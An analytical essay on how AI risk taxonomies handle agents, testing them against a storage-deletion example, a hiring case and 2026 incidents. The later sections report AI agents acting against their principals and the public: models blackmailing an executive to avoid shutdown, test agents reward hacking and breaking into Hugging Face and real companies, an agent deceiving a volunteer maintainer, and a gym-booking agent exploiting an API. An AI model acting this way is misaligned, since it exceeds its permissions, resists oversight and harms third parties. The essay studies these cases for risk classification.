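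In the storage case, version A would go under false or misleading information, much as it fitted the 2022 entry on poor information. Version B is harder to place. The agent acted against the firm's wishes, which matches the opening of the description of the subdomain on conflicting goals, but its only goal was the one the employee typed. Loss of human agency covers the delegation of key decisions, but it describes people who feel disempowered, not a firm that has lost its records. The best fit is probably lack of capability or robustness, whose longer description mentions designers who fail to provide safeguards against unintended consequences. Someone looking for agent accidents would then have to search through system failures from every kind of AI.

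### Entity, intent and timing

Slattery and colleagues found that some documents listed harms and others listed causes, so they made a second classification for causes. It started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had asked when an AI system becomes dangerous and whether the danger comes from outside or from the system itself. In the new version, coders answer three questions about each risk:

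- Entity: does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by something else ("Other")?
- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, or does the document not specify?
- Timing: does it occur before or after deployment, or at both stages or an unspecified one?

There was enough information to code 1,480 of the risks. The documents attributed 42 percent to AI and 38 percent to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 percent, and 62 percent of risks arose after deployment.

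An earlier draft had called the entity an "actor". An expert reviewer objected that the word blurred the difference between AI agents and AI tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The group changed the word to "entity", which takes no position on whether AI systems are agents. However, the coding doesn't distinguish tools from agents either. An AI system counts as the cause both when it generates harmful content and when it disempowers people. The effect is visible in the table, where coders attributed 87 percent of the risks from false information to the AI system, but only 74 percent of the risks in which AI pursues its own goals.

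Both versions of the storage case would probably receive the same code: AI, unintentional, after deployment. That combination accounts for 14 percent of the coded risks. It does not record whether a person was involved between the command and the loss.

Version B might fit the entity "Other", since the loss needed both the firm's grant of access and the system's command. Slattery and colleagues use this category for risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, and also for risks whose cause is ambiguous or missing. They report its share of risks as 21 percent in their text and 20 percent in a supplementary table. The 21 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share that the coders saw as interaction. Slattery and colleagues also say that the documents seldom worked out such effects explicitly.

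This matters more for agents than for chatbots. An agent accident nearly always involves somebody who gave the system access, so the cases the repository treats as leftovers would be the norm. In loss of human agency, the subdomain closest to delegation, half of the risks have the entity "Other" and the rest divide almost evenly between human and AI. This may mean that the causes are mixed, or only that the documents were vague.

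Intent is similarly hard to code. Under these definitions, an AI system can cause a risk intentionally without having a mind, as long as the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The coders marked 52 percent of the conflicting-goals risks as intentional on this basis. In version B, the deletion was an expected step towards a lower bill, but the loss of the only copy was not expected. The intent code therefore depends on which of the two is treated as the outcome.

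### Excessive agency

Security engineers had added a category for agents before the repository existed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released its first top ten list of risks for applications built on language models in August 2023, a few months after ChatGPT gained plugins. One of the ten entries was "Excessive Agency", which covers systems that can take damaging actions when a model produces unexpected or ambiguous output.

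OWASP traced the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, and version B had all three. The agent could delete files, although it only needed to list them to write a recommendation. Its credentials covered every folder, including the one with the backups, and no one had to confirm a deletion. Correcting any one of the three would have saved the records.

Chan and colleagues treated agency as a characteristic of a system, whereas the OWASP entry treats it as something a developer gives a system and may give too much of. The OWASP usage keeps the focus on the developer, as the critics of the word "agent" wanted. But the entry is narrower than the academic concept, because it doesn't cover goals that a system acquires in training.

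At the end of 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications. It expanded what had been one entry into ten, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and rogue agents. Most of the entries concern attackers, as is natural for a security organisation, and a loss without an attacker, like the one in version B, is not the typical case.

General guidance was slower to cover agents. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a Generative AI Profile to help organisations manage the risks of systems that generate text and images. It has no category for agents. The closest of its 12 areas concerns how people and AI systems work together, including overreliance. Slattery and colleagues coded the profile's risks under ten subdomains, none of which is conflicting goals, multi-agent risk or loss of human agency.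 NIST limited the profile to risks that already had an evidence base. This is sensible for guidance that organisations must spend money to follow, but it resembles DeepMind's exclusion of distant capabilities.

### Separating source, failure and harm

Later work tried to describe agent risks in more detail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents that can use outside tools and run commands with a user's privileges. They found nine recurring kinds of failure. In one, instruction confusion, ambiguous or conflicting instructions lead the system to violate constraints that its user intended. This closely matches version B. Others include poisoned memory, compromised plug-ins, and a chain of harmless actions that together do damage. They say that these kinds overlap and that one incident can involve several.

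*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, contains an argument against lists of this sort. Many of them put prompt injection (hiding instructions for the model in its input) beside unauthorised access, as though they were alternatives. But the first is where a risk comes from and the second is something that happens later in the same incident. The paper instead sorts every risk three times:

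- by source, with eight entries, such as a malicious user, a web page with hidden instructions, a corrupted tool, or a flaw in the model's own reasoning;
- by failure mode, with eleven entries, six about behaviour and five about the text an agent produces;
- by real-world harm, with ten entries, such as financial loss, damage to health, or unfair allocation.

These distinctions separate the two storage arrangements, but the repository's causal coding does not. The assistant in version A provided incomplete information, which is an output failure. The agent in version B took an "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", an entry that mentions ambiguous instructions, file changes and missing backups.

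The source of version B is less clear. Under user input, the scheme lists only malicious instructions and hidden ones, so it has no category for an honest employee who forgot to mention the customer records. A coder would have to choose either a flaw in the agent's own reasoning or incomplete information from its environment, since the list of files didn't show which were the only copies. The scheme also has no category for a firm that gives the agent more access than the job needs, so mistakes by the employee or the firm are attributed to the software.

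The three dimensions are also hard to keep apart. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a way the agent behaves in a later passage. Both readings make sense, because access to a payroll file may already harm the people listed in it and may also be a step towards theft.

### Risks from 2,078 job tasks

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, considered agents in the workplace. They argued that most existing risk lists are too general for a particular job, treat agents as purely technical systems, or rely on reported incidents and so miss harms that build up slowly.

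They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had GPT-4o mini write up to five risk scenarios for each. This produced 8,356 scenarios, to which they added 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of live agents. They started from an earlier taxonomy for generative AI and added categories for whatever didn't fit, ending with 15 categories.

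The largest category is erroneous actions, with 30.6 percent of the generated scenarios. It covers agents that misread a situation, give bad recommendations or carry out a task wrongly. Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop checking what the agent does, is second with 21.3 percent. In 97 percent of the erosion scenarios, the agent assists a person, as in version A. When an agent replaces the person, the scenarios shift to operational failures and financial losses, and version B would fit there.

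These shares describe what one language model wrote in reply to one prompt, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of scenarios from their own occupations at an average of 4.03 out of 5. They rated only ten scenarios for each of ten occupations, or about 100 of the 8,356. Their ratings support the claim that the scenarios are plausible, but not that the proportions are accurate.

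To find gaps, La Malfa and colleagues compared their categories with ten existing classifications. Nine fully covered discriminatory outcomes, but only two fully covered erroneous actions by an agent, and none fully covered operational or strategic failures in an organisation. Only two fully covered manipulation by an agent. One of these is the MIT repository, a general classification, although La Malfa and colleagues describe both as built specifically for agentic systems. General classifications therefore did better in the comparison than this description suggests.

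La Malfa and colleagues also asked 26 workers to classify five risks each using three taxonomies, including the repository's. With the repository's taxonomy, workers put 52 percent of their answers in the domain on AI system safety and failures, which La Malfa and colleagues call a catch-all. The domain was meant to cover what the 2022 taxonomy lacked, but it was so broad that it barely distinguished between the risks of workplace agents. La Malfa and colleagues' own taxonomy scored only slightly higher than the generative AI taxonomy on ease of use, 5.75 to 5.46 on a seven-point scale.

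### The auditors' version

In July 2026, Eticas, a company that sells audits of AI systems, published *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). "Agentic AI" is one of its ten categories, on the same level as "Bias and Fairness". Galdon Clavell et al. link their entries to 18 outside frameworks and say that including agents exposes a gap, because the major regulations were written before AI was deployed as agents.

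The accuracy of that claim depends on when one dates the arrival of agents. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about 17 months after the first ChatGPT plugins but before most firms used agents for real work. An audit company also has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps that its customers need help with. The gap still exists, though, and NIST's profile is an example of it.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish a risk from the mechanisms by which it arises, and this distinction is more useful than the new category. They record three mechanisms for leaks of personal data. A model can repeat something a user typed earlier, reproduce something it memorised in training, or mix up the data of two customers. Their example uses published test results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model disclosed e-mail addresses from its input in none of the trials when the testers only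 asked for them, in 51 percent after one example of a disclosure, and in 84 percent after three.

The company grades the same leak rate differently depending on the mechanism. Leaks of memorised data get the highest severity at a rate of 30 percent or more, but leaks of data that a user supplied get it only at 60 percent or more, because the user knew about the exposure. An agent e-mailing a customer list to a stranger could be another mechanism under the same risk, with its own threshold. The company keeps most of its thresholds private, though, so outsiders can't check whether it has set sensible ones for agents.

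### Three ways of adding agency

General classifications of AI risk treat agency as another category, as a property that makes existing harms worse, or as a separate axis of causes.

A firm tells an agent to fill a vacancy quickly and allows it to send rejections. There are 200 applicants, half of them women, all qualified. In the agent's records, people who have been out of work for over a year are slower to answer emails, so it rejects everyone with such a gap. Nobody mentioned sex and every rejection is polite, but the agent rejects 30 women and 10 men. That leaves 70 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men, a ratio of 0.78. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

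Adding a category for agents, as OWASP and Eticas did, makes it likely that somebody will write tests for them and take responsibility for the results. But the hiring agent belongs under both agents and discrimination, and Slattery and colleagues file each risk only under the most relevant category. If a firm follows that rule and files the case under agents, the testers will probably check whether the system stayed within its permissions, which it did. If the firm files it under discrimination, they may test how the model describes or ranks women and never run the agent on a full set of applications.

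Mitchell and colleagues treated autonomy as something that changes familiar risks. Their approach keeps the hiring case under equity, where people know how to compare selection rates, and treats the agent's autonomy as raising the risk. A recruiter who applied the same bad rule to 20 applications a day would need ten days to reject all 40 people, and a colleague might notice. The agent could finish in minutes. This approach suits discrimination well because discrimination was already on the list, but it doesn't help with harms that weren't. If the agent found an administrator's password and used it to read applicants' private files, the privacy violation would be an old harm made worse, but the list would have no category for the search for more access.

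With a separate causal axis, a coder can record both facts. Under the *AgentDoG* scheme, the source is a flaw in the agent's reasoning, the failure is flawed planning, and the harm is unfair allocation. A researcher could then count all discrimination whatever its cause, or all flawed planning whatever its result. But eight sources, eleven failures and ten harms make 880 combinations, and no test can cover most of them. The axis also covers only the causes someone has listed, and the firm's instruction to hurry and its decision to let rejections go out unread are not among the eight sources. The repository's entity question allows "human", but a coder who chose that answer would not record the agent's role.

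The causal axis seems the best of the three for describing what happened, provided it includes the people who deploy the system. OWASP's three kinds of excess would supply the missing sources, since somebody grants the system its functions, permissions and autonomy. A category with its own name and budget is probably more effective for getting attention inside an organisation.

### Discrimination and labour in the agent lists

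The 2022 taxonomy covered both discrimination and work. The table shows how far such harms survive in the later classifications.

| Classification | Discrimination | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | Three subdomains, including toxic content | Two subdomains, on inequality and job quality and on the devaluation of human effort |
| OWASP lists | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | None of nine failure kinds | None |
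| *AgentDoG* | One of ten harms | None |
| La Malfa and colleagues | One of 15 categories, with 4.2% of scenarios | Employment displacement, with 1%, and capability erosion, with 21.3% |
| Eticas | One of ten top-level categories | No top-level category |

The security lists omit these harms on purpose. Chen and colleagues excluded discussions of ethics and privacy that weren't about agents and didn't affect the design of a platform. That limit is reasonable for a review of security engineering, but a firm that uses such a list as its whole account of what an agent can do wrong would miss cases like the hiring agent, which was never hacked, misused no tool and exceeded no permission.

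*AgentDoG* keeps discrimination as a kind of harm, which can be combined with any source and any failure, but it doesn't keep harm to labour. The nearest category, "functional and opportunity harm", covers agents that do their jobs badly. It doesn't cover a worker who loses her job because an agent does it well.

Labour harms are most prominent, as one would expect, in a taxonomy of the workplace, but mostly as a loss of skill by people who still have jobs. Only 82 scenarios involve employment displacement, although half of them received the highest severity rating. The method probably explains much of this. La Malfa and colleagues say that risks to society are rare in their corpus because they asked about one task at a time, and the same should hold for redundancies. Someone who considers only the task of checking an invoice can more easily imagine an agent that checks it wrongly than an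 employer that closes the accounts department.

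## Classifying the unauthorised actions of AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published detailed accounts of agents that had done things nobody authorised. These accounts make it possible to test the classifications on real events, whereas the best-known earlier evidence came from an experiment.

### Blackmail at a fictional firm

In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called agentic misalignment. The term refers to models independently and intentionally choosing harmful actions, according to a version of Anthropic's text in an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

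In the main scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to pursue a particular goal. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In other scenarios, models leaked documents to a competitor or, in the most extreme one, cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

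Anthropic conceded that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal, and had placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that the emails almost suggested blackmail. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the trials where it called the situation real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it called it a test. This suggests that the artificial set-up, if anything, lowered the rate, although a model's statements about its situation are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

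The 96 percent rate comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time. Unsafe results on ODCV-Bench, a different kind of test, later gave the finding some support.

### What agents did in 2026

The largest event was the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission, including about 700 that joined the attack. METR is a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that had tested GPT-4.

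According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials belonging to customers of other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The two investigations differ slightly on motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause, with agents trying to look up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly sought information about the test's scoring software. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but their reasoning text showed they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

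METR had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, using labels that could overlap. Ninety-seven agents mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned a solution or other runs from a private dataset, and 66 mentioned shared credentials or infrastructure. Nobody checked these labels carefully. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture. Because of how OpenAI's scorer worked, the break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

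After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes breaches at three organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

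- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar gave the year as 2026.
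- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

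AISI found no real-world harm, though the agents had tried to deceive real people. It concluded that the agent acted to complete its task, and that the deception, which no one had requested, was a by-product. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says a second testing organisation reported further cases the same day.

All of these agents were under test, but a smaller incident in Melbourne happened in ordinary use. CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026) reports that a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant, to reserve a place in a popular early-morning gym class. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* reports that the agent found a weakness in the gym's access controls and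 exploited it, and that another member lost their place on the waiting list.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, treated the incident as an example of goal misalignment and linked it to specification gaming, another name for reward hacking (ASD, 2026). The public evidence is thinner than for the laboratory cases because it consists mainly of press coverage that began with one user's account.

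### Coding the events

The table classifies each event by the nearest risk in the 2022 taxonomy, the four characteristics proposed by Chan and colleagues, and the causal questions in the MIT repository. The ratings are rough judgements. Timing depends on the setting in which the event occurred, so a test counts as "before deployment" even if the model was already on sale.

| | Blackmail experiment | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's runs | Gym booking |
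|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 2022 risk | Manipulation | Malicious use: code for cyberattacks | Malicious use: code for cyberattacks | Malicious use: code for cyberattacks, and fraud | Malicious use: code for cyberattacks |
| Underspecification | High | High | High | High | High |
| Directness of impact | Medium: the executive has to give in | High | High | Medium: a volunteer had to approve the code | High |
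| Goal-directedness | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Long-term planning | Low | High: work shared out over several days | Medium | Medium | Low |
| MIT entity | AI | AI | AI, or human on Anthropic's own verdict | AI | AI |
| MIT intent | Intentional | Intentional | Unintentional, except for Opus 4.7 | Intentional, if the agent knew its targets were real | Unspecified |
| MIT timing | Before deployment | Before deployment | Before deployment | Before deployment | After deployment |

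### Malicious use without a malicious user

Four of the five events end up under malicious use, which assumes a user who means harm. But the users in the Hugging Face event were OpenAI's testers, who wanted to measure what the models could do before deciding how to restrict them, and Andrew wanted to go to the gym. The category fits the damage fairly well but doesn't fit the cause.

The error can still lead to a useful remedy, because filters built to detect attacks by malicious users can work whether a person or an AI agent starts them. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its publicly available models, which the testers had turned off, would have blocked the behaviour it found.

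The gym case shows a limit of this remedy. Andrew's request was as innocent as "cut our storage bill", so a model trained to refuse harmful requests had no reason to refuse it. The agent presumably had the ordinary safeguards too. Only a check on its actions could have helped, such as asking Andrew before it changed anyone else's booking.

Blackmail fits the older list better because the 2022 entry on manipulation allows for a system with an objective. However, that entry covers only a chatbot that manipulates the person talking to it. The blackmailed executive was not the model's user, and the harm came from an email that the model could send on its own.

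### What the newer codes leave out

The four characteristics separate all five events from a chat assistant that only gives advice, but they don't record whether an agent follows its instructions. METR found that the ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents did not follow these instructions. An agent that had obeyed and reported that the task was impossible would have received the same rating for underspecification.

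The gym agent incident has the lowest ratings of the four real events, but it is the only one in which an agent harmed someone in everyday use. A rule aimed at agents that plan far ahead would have missed both the gym agent and the storage agent.

The MIT question about intent depends on which outcomes were expected, and this is hard to judge when a model misunderstands its situation. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack called it "arguably unauthorized" in their reasoning and then went ahead, so "intentional" is a reasonable code. The three Claude models also attacked on purpose, but for most of the time they treated real companies as part of an exercise. They expected to break in but not to harm a real company.

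AISI could not determine when its agent had recognised that it was dealing with real people, and called the evidence mixed. Someone classifying the agent's actions therefore has to guess, or add a question about what the agent had been told and what it wrote about its surroundings in its reasoning text.

Three of the events in the table reached outside organisations or people during testing, so people outside a company can be hurt before release. A company that waits until release to apply its strictest controls will be too late for such cases.

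These actions are also hard to place in a subdomain of the MIT repository. The investigators mostly traced them to goals that people had set, and the harm came from how the agents pursued those goals, so the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones is an imperfect fit. The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began seeking access and credentials for the group, and that agents adopted goals from one another. METR describes agents that risked failing their own task to collect information for the others. No one had assigned them that goal, so the event also belongs under multi-agent risk.

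### The case that people explain these events

Another view is that classifications of human negligence are enough, without a category for agents. On this view, companies configured their tests badly and ignored warnings, and a gym left a weakness in its booking system. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, takes roughly this position, attributing the Anthropic breaches to malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The OECD warns against treating the monitor's entries as its official view. In a comment about the Hugging Face attack published by Scimex, an expert called the real story one of "economics, geopolitics and governance".

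The reports contain much evidence for this reading. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline without checking every route to the internet, and had set no limits on where they could look. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The earliest breach was in April, but Anthropic discovered it only in the July review. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent couldn't solve the task within its permitted scope. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

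OpenAI's case is the most damaging to its managers. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The choice of tasks also mattered, because agents with tasks they could do had much less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

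In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These admissions are fairly credible because they go against the company's interest, and they are strong evidence that people could have prevented the attack with existing tools.

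### The case that the models matter

Agents in the same situation acted differently, and a fault in the test can't explain why. METR looked at 533 agents active on the message board when the Hugging Face attack began, and found that over 90 percent soon joined in. Others refused, and OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one that called the attack "clearly unethical." Another took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

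The AI Security Institute's runs allow a rough comparison between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The five other models took none in 44 combined runs. The runs weren't independent, which weakens the comparison, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. The other models may also have been less able to carry out such actions, whatever their tendencies. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the conduct, since the institute also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

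Anthropic's three models received the same false statement about the internet. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 continued and Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all. Anthropic noted that its newest model had behaved best, but also that the three incidents were not a controlled experiment. They came from different tests, so the comparison shows only that more than one response was possible.

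Neither reading describes an agent that set out to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

### Whether accountability is enough

Both readings can be true of the same event. The open connection let Anthropic's models reach real companies, and without it none of them would have caused a breach. The models' behaviour explains why two attacks continued and one stopped, so the choice of model affected how far the damage went.

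The rival reading is largely right about who should answer for the harm. No investigator proposed that a model should bear responsibility, and Chan and colleagues had kept agency and responsibility separate for this reason. The entry "OpenAI ran an unsafe test and didn't stop it" would be accurate and useful to a court or a regulator.

A classification limited to human decisions would be less useful to the people who have to train the next model. OpenAI's technical report traces part of the behaviour to training, which sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and such conduct became more common as a run went on. Rewarding it was also a human mistake, but OpenAI found the mistake by sorting the agents' conduct into types, such as probing the infrastructure or sending unauthorised messages, and counting each type over time. A classification of human decisions alone would not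 have included those types.

Each company also has reasons to prefer one reading. "Operational failure" protects the reputation of the models Anthropic sells. "Misaligned agents" draws attention away from OpenAI's managers, as Nguyen and colleagues had feared, although OpenAI admitted failures of both kinds. The outside inquiry could not determine how much each kind contributed, because its agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the warnings, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR disclosed these limits, but because of them most of the public evidence on human decisions at OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

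In the gym case, even accountability is unsettled. The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, quoted by eSecurity Planet, said that liability in Australia could involve the user, the developer of the software that directed the agent, or the developer of the model. ASD lists ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable weaknesses among the factors that make such behaviour more likely, and responsibility for these could fall on different people. To decide who was accountable, an investigator would need to know what Andrew asked for, what access he gave, and whether the model had a record of exploiting weaknesses it came across.
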